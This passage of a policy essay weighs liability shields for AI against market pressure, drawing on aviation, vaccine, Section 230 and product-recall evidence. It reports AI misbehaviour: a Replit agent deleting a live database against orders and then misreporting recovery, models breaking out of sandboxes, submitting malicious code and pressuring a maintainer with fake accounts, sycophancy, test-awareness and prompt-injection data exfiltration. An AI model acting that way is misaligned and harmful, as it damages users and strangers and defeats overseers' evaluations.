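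*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the act, while accounting for factors such as model, year of manufacture and the normal effects of age. Losing the right to sue reduced a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66%. The reduction was nearly the same among planes that turned 18 after the act passed. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, which suggests that the result did not simply reflect something else about 18-year-old planes. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok's summary of the version published in 2012, gives a reduction of 13.6%.

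Accidents can fall when owners bear more of the risk. Owners who expect compensation gain less from taking precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $200,000, and the owner expects to recover half of that from the manufacturer. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point is then worth $1,000 a year to the owner, compared with $2,000 if the owner can't sue. If the precaution costs $1,500 a year, only an owner who can't sue will pay for it.

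The behavior of owners and pilots fits this explanation. Helland and Tabarrok found that after the act, owners retired more of their old planes and pilots flew much less at night. To measure other precautions, they looked at accidents that the FAA blamed entirely on the weather, since the pilots in those accidents should resemble pilots in general. Pilots in such accidents after the act were more likely than those in earlier ones to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had a recent inspection.

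The evidence that the act saved lives is weaker. The 2008 version of the paper estimated that the overall fall in accidents prevented 58 deaths, but a separate analysis in it found that only minor accidents declined. In a later summary, Tabarrok reported that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also declined.

The study provides little evidence on whether liability makes manufacturers design safer products, because it was deliberately limited to planes whose designs they could not change. The act may also have had little effect on new designs, because manufacturers remained liable for each new plane for 18 years. At a 10% discount rate, a $1 million judgment 18 years away is worth only about $180,000 today. Helland and Tabarrok also warned against applying their results to other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and owners have a lot of safety information.

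Liability may even have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and estimate that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. They calculate that the fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The 90% estimate is probably too high, because GAO's experts also blamed the drop in sales on recessions, the cost of owning a plane and declining interest in flying.

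### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents began suing the manufacturers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they believed had caused brain damage in their children. By the middle of the decade they were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year, though later research found little support for their belief. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The industry argued that the country would run out of childhood vaccines unless Congress acted.

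Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A family must now take its claim to a federal program before it can sue the manufacturer. The family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. If it doesn't match, the family has to prove causation.

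A tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the program. The tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25. The program covers medical care, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers, even in many unsuccessful cases, so a family without much money can bring a claim. It has paid out more than $5 billion since it opened in 1988.

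The payouts are rare compared with the number of vaccinations. DTaP, a milder vaccine, replaced DTP in the 1990s. Distributors shipped about 130 million doses of DTaP in the United States from 2006 through 2024. The *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) from HRSA, which runs the program, lists 193 compensated DTaP cases and 153 dismissed ones among claims filed since 2006. That is about one compensated case for every 670,000 doses. Most of the 193 were settlements, which do not establish that the vaccine caused the injury.

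A family can reject the program's decision and sue, but the act bars claims over unavoidable side effects if the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that the act rules out every claim that a different design would have been safer. The tax does not replace the incentive those claims gave manufacturers to design safer vaccines, because a manufacturer pays the same amount per dose however safe its vaccine is.

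The program therefore depends on the FDA checking vaccines before anyone sells them. The FDA licenses a vaccine only after clinical trials and can withdraw the license later. Prior approval also makes the compensation table possible. Officials can list a vaccine's likely injuries because they know exactly what it contains and because millions of people receive the same product under medical supervision.

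Dissenting from the 2011 decision, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that nobody would make manufacturers improve an approved vaccine, because the FDA does not require the safest possible design. The switch to DTaP, which came after manufacturers gained their protection, is some evidence against this. But Japan had used similar vaccines since 1981, so American manufacturers might have switched sooner if families could still have sued over the old design. The act kept manufacturers in the market, but its effect on vaccine safety is unclear.

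In 2005, Congress gave broader immunity to companies that make vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies, with less generous compensation for people injured by these products. They usually have one year to file a claim, and they can't appeal a denial to a court or recover anything for pain and suffering. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1, 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible (less than 2%) and paid 90. Some claimants never submitted the required medical records, so the rejected claims weren't necessarily all valid. COVID vaccines still fall under this program rather than the one from 1986, according to CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*.

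### Internet services

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act began as a response to a lawsuit over posts on an online bulletin board. In 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it screened what people posted. In 1991, another judge had rejected a similar claim against CompuServe, which did not review posts in advance. Online services complained that the law now punished them for removing offensive material, and that they could not check everything their users wrote.

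In 1996, Congress barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protected services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A person harmed by a post can still sue its author, and the immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. But Congress created no fund for victims, no regulator, and no duty to remove harmful posts.

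The courts soon interpreted this protection broadly. In 1995, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls, including death threats, and AOL was slow to remove the advertisements after he complained. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that AOL was immune even though it had known about the advertisements. It reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would remove almost anything that someone complained about.

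Supporters credit Section 230 with making the modern internet possible. The law professor Jeff Kosseff called its central provision "the twenty-six words that created the internet." Supporters argue that a start-up could never have hosted millions of reviews, videos and comments if each one might have led to a lawsuit. Defending even a weak case can cost more than a small website earns, so early dismissal is valuable.

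Critics such as the law professor Danielle Citron accept that the immunity helped the industry grow but think it also protects services that ignore or encourage abuse. In one case, a man's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. The man complained repeatedly, but a federal appeals court rejected his claims against Grindr in 2019, largely because of Section 230. Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes proposed limiting the immunity to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about.

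Nobody has reliably measured how much of the internet's growth came from Section 230 or how much harm went uncompensated because of it. Under copyright law, American services have since 1998 generally had to remove infringing material after a valid complaint to keep their protection from damages. They built large systems to handle these complaints, and YouTube developed software that automatically finds copies of copyrighted videos. The European Union adopted a similar rule for all kinds of illegal content in 2000. Both examples suggest that services can survive with narrower protection than Section 230 gives, although the largest American services had that broader protection at home while they grew.

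Narrowing a liability shield can also do harm by leading companies to withdraw lawful services. In 2018, Congress removed internet services' immunity for some claims involving sex trafficking. Craigslist responded by closing its entire personals section, including ordinary dating advertisements, because it could not separate lawful advertisements from unlawful ones without taking a legal risk.

### How AI compares

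The case for limiting liability is strongest for nuclear power and vaccines, because Congress also gave victims a source of compensation and relied on a regulator that could stop a dangerous product before it hurt anyone. Both protections were necessary because the limit mostly affected people who had no control over the safety of the reactor or vaccine.

The aircraft act provided no compensation fund, but it mainly barred claims by people who could protect themselves. Pilots cause more than two-thirds of general aviation accidents, and an owner can choose to retire an old plane. Passengers are a partial exception, since they may know little about the plane's condition. Section 230 had neither a fund nor a regulator, and it barred claims by people like Zeran, who could do nothing to prevent the harm.

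| | Can a regulator measure the risk? | Do victims get paid? | Who is best placed to prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fairly well, except for the rarest accidents | Yes, up to about $16.3 billion | The reactor's operator |
| Small aircraft over 18 years old | Yes, from testing and accident records | Not by the manufacturer, with exceptions such as people on the ground | Usually the owner and pilot |
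| Vaccines under the 1986 act | Yes, from trials and monitoring | Yes, from a tax on each dose | The manufacturer |
| Internet services | No regulator approves them | Only if the author can pay | The author, or the service once it knows |
| Frontier AI | Not yet for the worst harms | Only if a lawsuit succeeds | Usually the developer, but sometimes the user |

A regulator would find the risk from AI much harder to measure than the risk from a reactor. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and which combinations of failures would damage the core. An AI agent has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Clinical trials are also a poor template, because a vaccine stays the same after approval, whereas developers often update their models. Evaluators can discover that a model is able to attack a computer network without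 learning how likely it is to do so in any given year. Heyes's objection to the nuclear estimates applies even more strongly to AI, since the developers don't know the odds either.

Victims of AI have no equivalent of the nuclear or vaccine funds, and the Illinois, California and federal proposals for AI shields would not have created one. Congress could require developers to share the cost of a disaster, as reactor owners do, but there are far fewer developers to share it. If six frontier developers each promised $158 million, they would raise only $948 million. Matching the $15 billion in the nuclear industry's second layer would require $2.5 billion from each. The largest companies could afford this, but it might bankrupt a smaller one.

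How a liability limit affects prevention depends on the kind of harm. A radiologist who uses an AI model can catch some of its mistakes, a little like the pilot of an old plane, and this is the best argument for the RISE Act's immunity. But Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI trained or tested the agents that attacked it. The aircraft act preserved the claims of people who were not aboard. Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed the claims of outsiders like these if an agent caused a large enough disaster, and it would not have provided a compensation fund or required a regulator's approval.

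The original argument for Price-Anderson is also weaker for AI. In 1957, companies said they would probably not build reactors without a limit on liability. AI companies have already built and sold frontier models without one. If developers or their suppliers began to leave the market because of lawsuits, as vaccine manufacturers did in the 1980s, the case for a limit would be stronger. Congress should probably be wary of calling such a limit temporary, since reactor owners still have theirs almost 70 years later.

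## The argument that unsafe AI cannot be sold

A developer shielded from all liability could still lose customers. If customers refused to use unsafe AI, the developer would have to spend money on safety despite the shield. This pressure is real, but it works well only for errors that harm the customer and that the customer can detect.

### What Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei expect from the market

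In a post on X on September 15, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," and that this gives AI labs a strong natural incentive to align them. He thinks trust and alignment are quickly becoming the capabilities that most distinguish one agent from another. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. If he is right, labs compete partly on safety, so competition between them makes AI safer.

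The argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so a chatbot that is wrong one time in fifty is still useful. An agent that books the wrong flight one time in fifty needs constant supervision, which removes most of the reason to use it. Developers who want to sell agents that work alone have to make them trustworthy first.

Huang made a related argument the same day at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said a company that notices a safety problem should pause and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can," according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He called the choice between speed and safe products a false one and saw no need for new laws. Amodei, speaking earlier at the event, said companies were using perhaps 5% or 10%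 of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. On that estimate, customers would still have plenty to gain from existing models during a slowdown.

Amodei also relies on market pressure. In his November essay, he describes a "race to the top," in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" lead the others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

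The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience, mostly concerning researchers rather than customers. But he identifies a kind of pressure that Zuckerberg left out. A lab may adopt a safety practice to attract scarce engineers even if no user ever hears about it. Amodei also calls the opposite race, in which competition lowers standards, "very real," which is one reason he wants legislation as well. He and Zuckerberg agree that market pressure exists but disagree about whether it is enough.

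### What removing an error is worth

Suppose an AI agent makes an error in one task out of 1,000, and each error costs its user $500. The average loss is 50 cents per task. A well-informed buyer who would pay $2 for a task with no risk of error will pay only $1.50 for one with this risk, so eliminating the errors is worth up to 50 cents a task to the developer. If customers run 400 million tasks a year, it is worth up to $200 million a year. The developer would reject a fix that cost 70 cents a task, and its customers would agree, because they would not want to pay 70 cents to avoid an average loss of 50 cents.

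Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give a similar example in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. If customers know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay for it, and the manufacturer will include it. The developer and the chainsaw maker behave as they would under strict liability in the accident model, but without the legal costs.

The result depends on three conditions:

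- The buyer bears the loss. If the buyer's bank refunds $400 of each $500 error, the buyer loses only 10 cents a task on average, and the developer's reward for removing the error falls to 10 cents too.
- The buyer can observe the error rate. A buyer who thinks errors happen once in 5,000 tasks will also deduct only 10 cents.
- The buyer can switch. Someone who runs 200 tasks a year would save $100 a year by moving to an equally priced agent without the error. If moving passwords, preferences and connected accounts takes $150 worth of time, the switch pays for itself only after 18 months.

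Businesses meet the second condition much more easily than individuals do. A person who runs 200 tasks a year has an 82% chance of seeing no errors, and will probably conclude that the agent is reliable. A company that runs 100,000 tasks can expect about 100 errors, which it can compare with the 50 or so it would expect from an agent with half the error rate. Individuals have to rely on reviews, news reports and the developer's claims.

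Many businesses also buy AI through another company, and in Tsoy's model the original developer then captures only part of the value of its safety work.

Even if a buyer meets all three conditions, Huang's claim about speed does not fully follow. Some precautions, such as automated tests that catch mistakes early, can make a product both safer and quicker to build, but others take time. Suppose a developer could remove the 50-cent error by delaying its agent for three months. This would add $200 million to what customers would pay, but the delay would cost the developer $300 million in profit, $200 million of which would go to a rival that released its agent first.

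The developer would lose $100 million overall by waiting, so it releases the faulty agent. But only $100 million of the cost of waiting is a loss to society, because the rest is profit that goes to the rival. Society would therefore gain about $100 million from the delay. If both companies waited, neither would lose customers to the other, which is the commercial logic behind Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing.

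### What Meta's Muse shows about customer pressure

Zuckerberg's evidence is Muse, a personal agent for adults that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other companies to do the same.

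A voluntary delay is good evidence of motive because it costs money. Meta gave up months of growth in a market where rivals were already selling agents. But safety may not have been the only cause. In early July, Zuckerberg told employees that the development of AI agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026). An agent that isn't good enough to sell has to be delayed even if it is safe, and Meta has not published anything that would show how much each reason contributed.

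Meta emphasized safety and privacy when it launched Muse, and told customers that each agent runs on its own secure virtual machine. A company advertises what it thinks customers want, so this supports Zuckerberg's view of demand. It is weaker evidence of whether customers got what Meta advertised.

Within about ten weeks, Muse had more than 10 million downloads and Meta employees were complaining about it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which employees reported messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One employee, who was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing, received two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with the agent and feared the balances belonged to someone else. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted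 messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps.

The bank balances were made up, not leaked, according to Ma (2026) in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts that were meant to engage users between sessions but tended to produce false messages about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Commercial pressure gives Meta a reason to make its agent trustworthy, but it also gave the company a reason to build a feature that made the agent less trustworthy.

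As for the Signal message, a spokesperson said that Android users must choose to give any app access to their notifications, though one employee had found that permission switched on by default. Meta also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that this testing helps it design privacy safeguards. The episode is consistent with a company looking for faults before its customers find them.

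The 10 million downloads show that an agent can spread widely before the public learns much about its error rate. They don't show that customers accept these faults, because most of the downloads presumably came before the Reuters report, and a download doesn't show whether someone kept using the agent.

Other companies reacted more firmly. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let AI agents enter customers' accounts and act for them, and that Amazon refused to let Muse shop on its site. An agent that can't use a bank or a large store is worth less to its owner, so these refusals give Meta a financial reason to satisfy the companies. A bank is also better than any single user at spotting errors, because it sees millions of transactions. Amazon's refusal is weaker evidence of concern about safety, since Amazon has other reasons to keep shoppers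 away from a competitor's agent.

In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) raises the concern that Muse users may share other people's details with the agent. If those people don't use Muse themselves, they can't put pressure on Meta by leaving it.

### Other products that companies changed after failures

The clearest case of a customer forcing a safety improvement came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Lemkin described this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive apologized and offered a refund, and within days the company had started to separate customers' live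 databases from the ones its agent could experiment on.

All three conditions were present. Lemkin bore the loss, noticed it at once, and could have moved to any of several competing products. Replit also risked losing customers who read his posts, so one small failure threatened far more revenue than his subscription.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 only partly supports the argument, because users helped cause the problem as well as correct it. The update made the chatbot flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Users mocked it online, and OpenAI began removing it within days. But the company later explained that it had relied too heavily on users' approval ratings in training, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

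Regulatory pressure contributed to some restrictions that might look like responses to the market. Meta added parental controls to its chatbots and in January 2026 paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. Fortune (2026) attributes both steps to pressure that included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and reports of inappropriate exchanges with minors. Nothing in these events suggests that Meta acted because teenagers had stopped using the characters.

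### Why businesses hold back from using agents

Surveys of businesses are better evidence about ordinary demand than a few famous failures. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* surveyed nearly 2,000 people across many industries. About 23% said their organization was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with them. Among those whose organizations used AI, about half had seen it cause at least one bad result, and nearly a third had seen problems caused by inaccuracy.

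LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the field in late 2025. About a third named the quality of an agent's work as the main obstacle to using it, which was the most common answer. Security came second among respondents at large companies.

These answers support Zuckerberg, because any company that is holding back might buy a more reliable agent. They also show which improvements customers will pay for. A respondent who complains about quality mostly wants an agent that does its job correctly. Developers can satisfy that customer without learning whether the agent would attack a stranger's computers if that helped it finish a task. Both surveys also record what people say about their purchases, not what they would pay for a safer agent.

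### Agents that follow hostile instructions

An agent that reads web pages and email may encounter instructions written by a criminal, such as hidden text on a web page telling agents to forward their users' password-reset emails. If the agent obeys, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant send out confidential company data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

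Market pressure should work best against this kind of failure, because the victim is usually the customer who bought the agent, and the losses can be large. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average cost of a breach at about $4.4 million. If an insecure agent raised a company's yearly chance of such a breach by half a percentage point, it would cost the company about $22,000 a year on average. A fully informed company would pay up to that much more each year for a secure agent.

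IBM's report also suggests that customers are not yet very careful. About 13% of the organizations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI. These customers may have demanded less security from developers than their losses justified.

Anthropic limited the initial release of its browser agent for security reasons. In August 2025, it tested the agent against 123 attempted prompt injections, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic first released the agent to only 1,000 paying customers. By November, it was offering the agent more widely and reported that, with a newer model and better defenses, about 1% of attacks succeeded, which it still described as a meaningful risk. The company gave up sales while its agent was easy to hijack and expanded them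 as security improved, as we would expect if Zuckerberg's argument is right.

Anthropic reported another large improvement in 2026. It deliberately weakened a sandbox (an isolated environment) and tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

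Businesses have reason to want this, since an agent that uses credentials without permission could do great damage inside a company's systems. But the improvement has several other possible causes. Anthropic describes safety as its mission, the July attack had embarrassed the industry, and governments were considering new rules. The result shows that a developer can reduce this behavior quickly, but not which pressure led it to try.

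The true improvement may also be smaller than the measured one. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes Mythos 5.2's behavior in real use harder to predict. A customer who read only the 3.1% figure might overestimate how safe the model is.

### Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability

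Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability may add little if customers can make companies careful. Their argument is more demanding than the one Zuckerberg and Huang make. Shavell also developed the accident model that supports liability.

Polinsky and Shavell collected examples of products that lost customers after a safety scare:

| Product | What customers learned | Effect |
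|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | Seven people died after taking contaminated capsules | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Gerber baby food, 1986 | Jars of peaches contained bits of glass | Market share fell from 72% to 52% |
| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Drivers reported sudden acceleration | US sales fell by 69% |
| Odwalla juice, 1996 | Bacteria killed one person and made sixty ill | Sales fell by 90% |

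Customers also rewarded precautions. Tylenol's market share recovered to 24% after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Volvo could charge more for its cars because of their reputation for safety in crashes, and Cirrus became the leading maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting them with parachutes.

The Audi case is less encouraging than the others. A federal study later attributed the sudden acceleration to driver error, so Audi lost most of its American sales over a defect its cars may not have had. Because customers respond to what they believe about a product, a company can sometimes gain as much from reassuring them as from making the product safer.

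The argument is that market pressure and safety regulation already make many products fairly safe, especially widely sold ones, because journalists and officials pay attention to anything that could hurt thousands of people. Lawsuits should therefore get credit only for the safety they add, and that added safety has to justify their cost. Companies and victims together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

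Polinsky and Shavell contrast two precautions. Car buyers learned to value electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, and manufacturers installed it before any rule required them to. But buyers and regulators might not realize that a shield on a lawnmower would stop it from throwing stones. In that case, a manufacturer might add the shield only because it feared a lawsuit.

Their evidence came from small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. Lawsuits in these industries increased sharply in the 1970s and 1980s without a measurable improvement in safety. John Graham studied five motor vehicle problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to concern about their reputations. Liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases.

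Polinsky and Shavell concluded that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. A 2012 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise argued that product liability should be used quite selectively because market forces encourage safer products. But Polinsky and Shavell limited their argument to injuries to a company's customers. They supported liability more strongly when a product injures strangers, who aren't customers and so can't respond by buying less.

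### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), by two other law professors, argues that this is far too little evidence for abolishing a whole body of law. It points out that the proposal would apply even when a manufacturer's carelessness is proven. A woman burned by a defective toaster could recover nothing from its manufacturer, even if she proved that the company had recklessly ignored the risk of fire.

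They accused Polinsky and Shavell of holding lawsuits to a higher standard than markets or regulators. In their view, Polinsky and Shavell accepted a few examples of falling sales as proof that markets work, but wanted statistical evidence of an effect from lawsuits, which few researchers had tried to measure. Graham's study illustrates the disagreement. He never found liability necessary for the improvements, but he found that it contributed to most of them and sometimes seemed to speed them up. An earlier study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, based on interviews with executives at large companies, found that liability influenced product design more than either regulation or reputation did, but that lawsuits often gave companies no clear idea of what to change.

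Goldberg and Zipursky had three further objections:

- Customers learn slowly. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.
- Lawsuits help to inform customers. A journalist may learn about a dangerous product only because a victim sued and obtained the company's documents, so market pressure might weaken if the lawsuits stopped.
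- If lawsuits and regulations duplicate each other, this is as much a reason to abolish the regulations as to abolish the lawsuits.

The second objection is very persuasive for AI. Much of what the public knows about ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine comes from his parents' lawsuit, and the figure of more than 80 incidents involving OpenAI's agents comes from California's lawsuit. A parent choosing a chatbot, or a company choosing an agent, can react to those facts only because someone published them. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that litigation can inform buyers in this way but gave it little weight.

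Polinsky and Shavell based their conclusion on market pressure together with regulation, so their own test also gives little support to the officials and executives who oppose new AI rules. Car manufacturers face a federal agency whose budget was more than $856 million when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, and drug companies need the FDA's approval. No American agency has comparable power over AI models. Their reasoning therefore suggests that product liability matters more for AI than for cars.

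The same reasoning creates a problem for anyone who, like Sacks and Zuckerberg, relies on both customers and lawsuits to make AI companies careful. If customers already made these companies take every worthwhile precaution, lawsuits would add only legal bills. Defending lawsuits therefore means accepting that pressure from customers is sometimes not enough. Bessent's warning about a liability exemption makes sense only if that is true.

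### How recalls affect a company's value

If companies lose future sales by selling unsafe products, a company's share price should fall when it announces a recall. Economists test this by comparing the share price after the announcement with the price they would have predicted from the rest of the market's movements. For example, if a company worth $100 billion loses 2% of its value on a day when the market doesn't move, and the repairs will cost $300 million, the other $1.7 billion of the loss must reflect something else investors expect.

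Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method to study drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of replacing or repairing the products. Competitors lost value too, perhaps because customers had become wary of the whole industry. If so, a company can suffer for a rival's carelessness and may not get the full benefit of its own caution.

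Later studies made the result less certain. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected the data on cars and found little evidence of a significant loss. But Brad Barber and Masako Darrough, who studied American and Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992, again found that recalls reduced the companies' value. David Dranove and Chris Olsen attributed the losses after several drug safety scares mainly to investors' fear of tougher regulation rather than lost sales.

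A study of airlines gives clearer support to the market argument. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost value after crashes that were their own fault but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to the airline's damaged reputation. But passengers have unusually good information, because a plane crash is impossible to hide and a public agency investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

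None of these studies measures customer pressure alone, because a fall in share price also reflects the lawsuits and new rules that investors expect. If a company's market value falls by $1.7 billion more than the cost of repairs, investors might expect it to lose $1 billion in sales and $700 million in lawsuits. A liability shield would remove the $700 million loss, and possibly some of the lost sales if customers would have learned about the defect from the trials.

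Recalling an AI model is also much cheaper than recalling a car. OpenAI could replace its flattering update within days, without customers having to bring anything in for repair. Developers can therefore correct a mistake more easily once customers notice it, but releasing a model too early also costs them less.

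## Harms that customers have little reason to prevent

Customers push a developer to fix failures that they notice and that cost them money. Many of the failures people fear most from AI would hurt people other than the customers, or would stay hidden until they caused a disaster. Sometimes customers like the very feature that makes a model dangerous. Even when customers do want more safety, a developer may still release a model early if a rival won't delay its own.

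### Strangers who bear the loss

The agent whose errors cost its users an average of 50 cents a task could instead impose that cost on strangers. For example, it might overload small websites and knock them offline while comparing prices. A selfish user would pay nothing for a fix because the user loses nothing. The developer's reward for removing the errors would therefore fall from $200 million a year to zero, although the errors would do as much damage as before.

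The July break-in at Hugging Face harmed this kind of third party. It happened during an internal test, so no customer could have prevented it by refusing to pay.

A second case came to light the same month. AISI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

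AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The 9 runs are therefore weak evidence of how often a paying customer's agent would do this. But they show why testing can endanger outsiders. Testers remove the protections that customers get so they can find out what a model can do, and they do this before the model has any customers who could stop using it.

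The strongest argument that the market could still discourage these harms is that an agent that attacks a stranger might also attack its owner. A business that read about what happened in July could reasonably worry about what OpenAI's agents would do inside its own network. If enough customers reasoned this way, harm to strangers would reduce the developer's sales.

OpenAI's sales did not visibly suffer. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, which began in July, up almost 50% from the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Revenue had grown only 18% in the second quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the faster growth to demand for newer models and business products. Investors also remained interested. In September, some offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion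 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*), and in November the company reportedly raised money at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

These figures show that OpenAI did not lose enough customers to stop growing, but it may have lost some. OpenAI cut its prices and sold new models in the same months, and it might have grown faster without the break-in. Revenue at Anthropic, its closest rival, rose about 47% in the same quarter, so a rough comparison gives no sign that customers switched in large numbers. Price cuts may have hidden some switching, though, and Anthropic had an embarrassing incident of its own.

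OpenAI's growth then stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. Customers who reacted late, after the autumn's lawsuits and disclosures, could have caused this, but so could stronger competitors or lower prices. The revenue totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

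### What pollution costs the polluter

One company's revenue after one incident is too little evidence to show whether markets penalize companies for harming people who aren't their customers. Economists have better evidence from pollution, which usually hurts people who live near a factory rather than people who buy from it.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used the same method as the studies of recalls. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured how each company's share price moved over the two days around the first press report. They compared the losses with the fines, which they could document in 148 cases, and with other legal costs such as damages and cleanup.

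Companies penalized for pollution lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. A polluter that had to pay $20 million would typically have lost about $20 million in market value. If investors had also expected customers to leave, the loss should have been larger. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law disciplines polluters more than damage to their reputation does.

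Wehrly later returned to the question in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), which reproduced the original result and then repeated the study on newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases than in the original ones, and on average there was again no significant loss of reputation.

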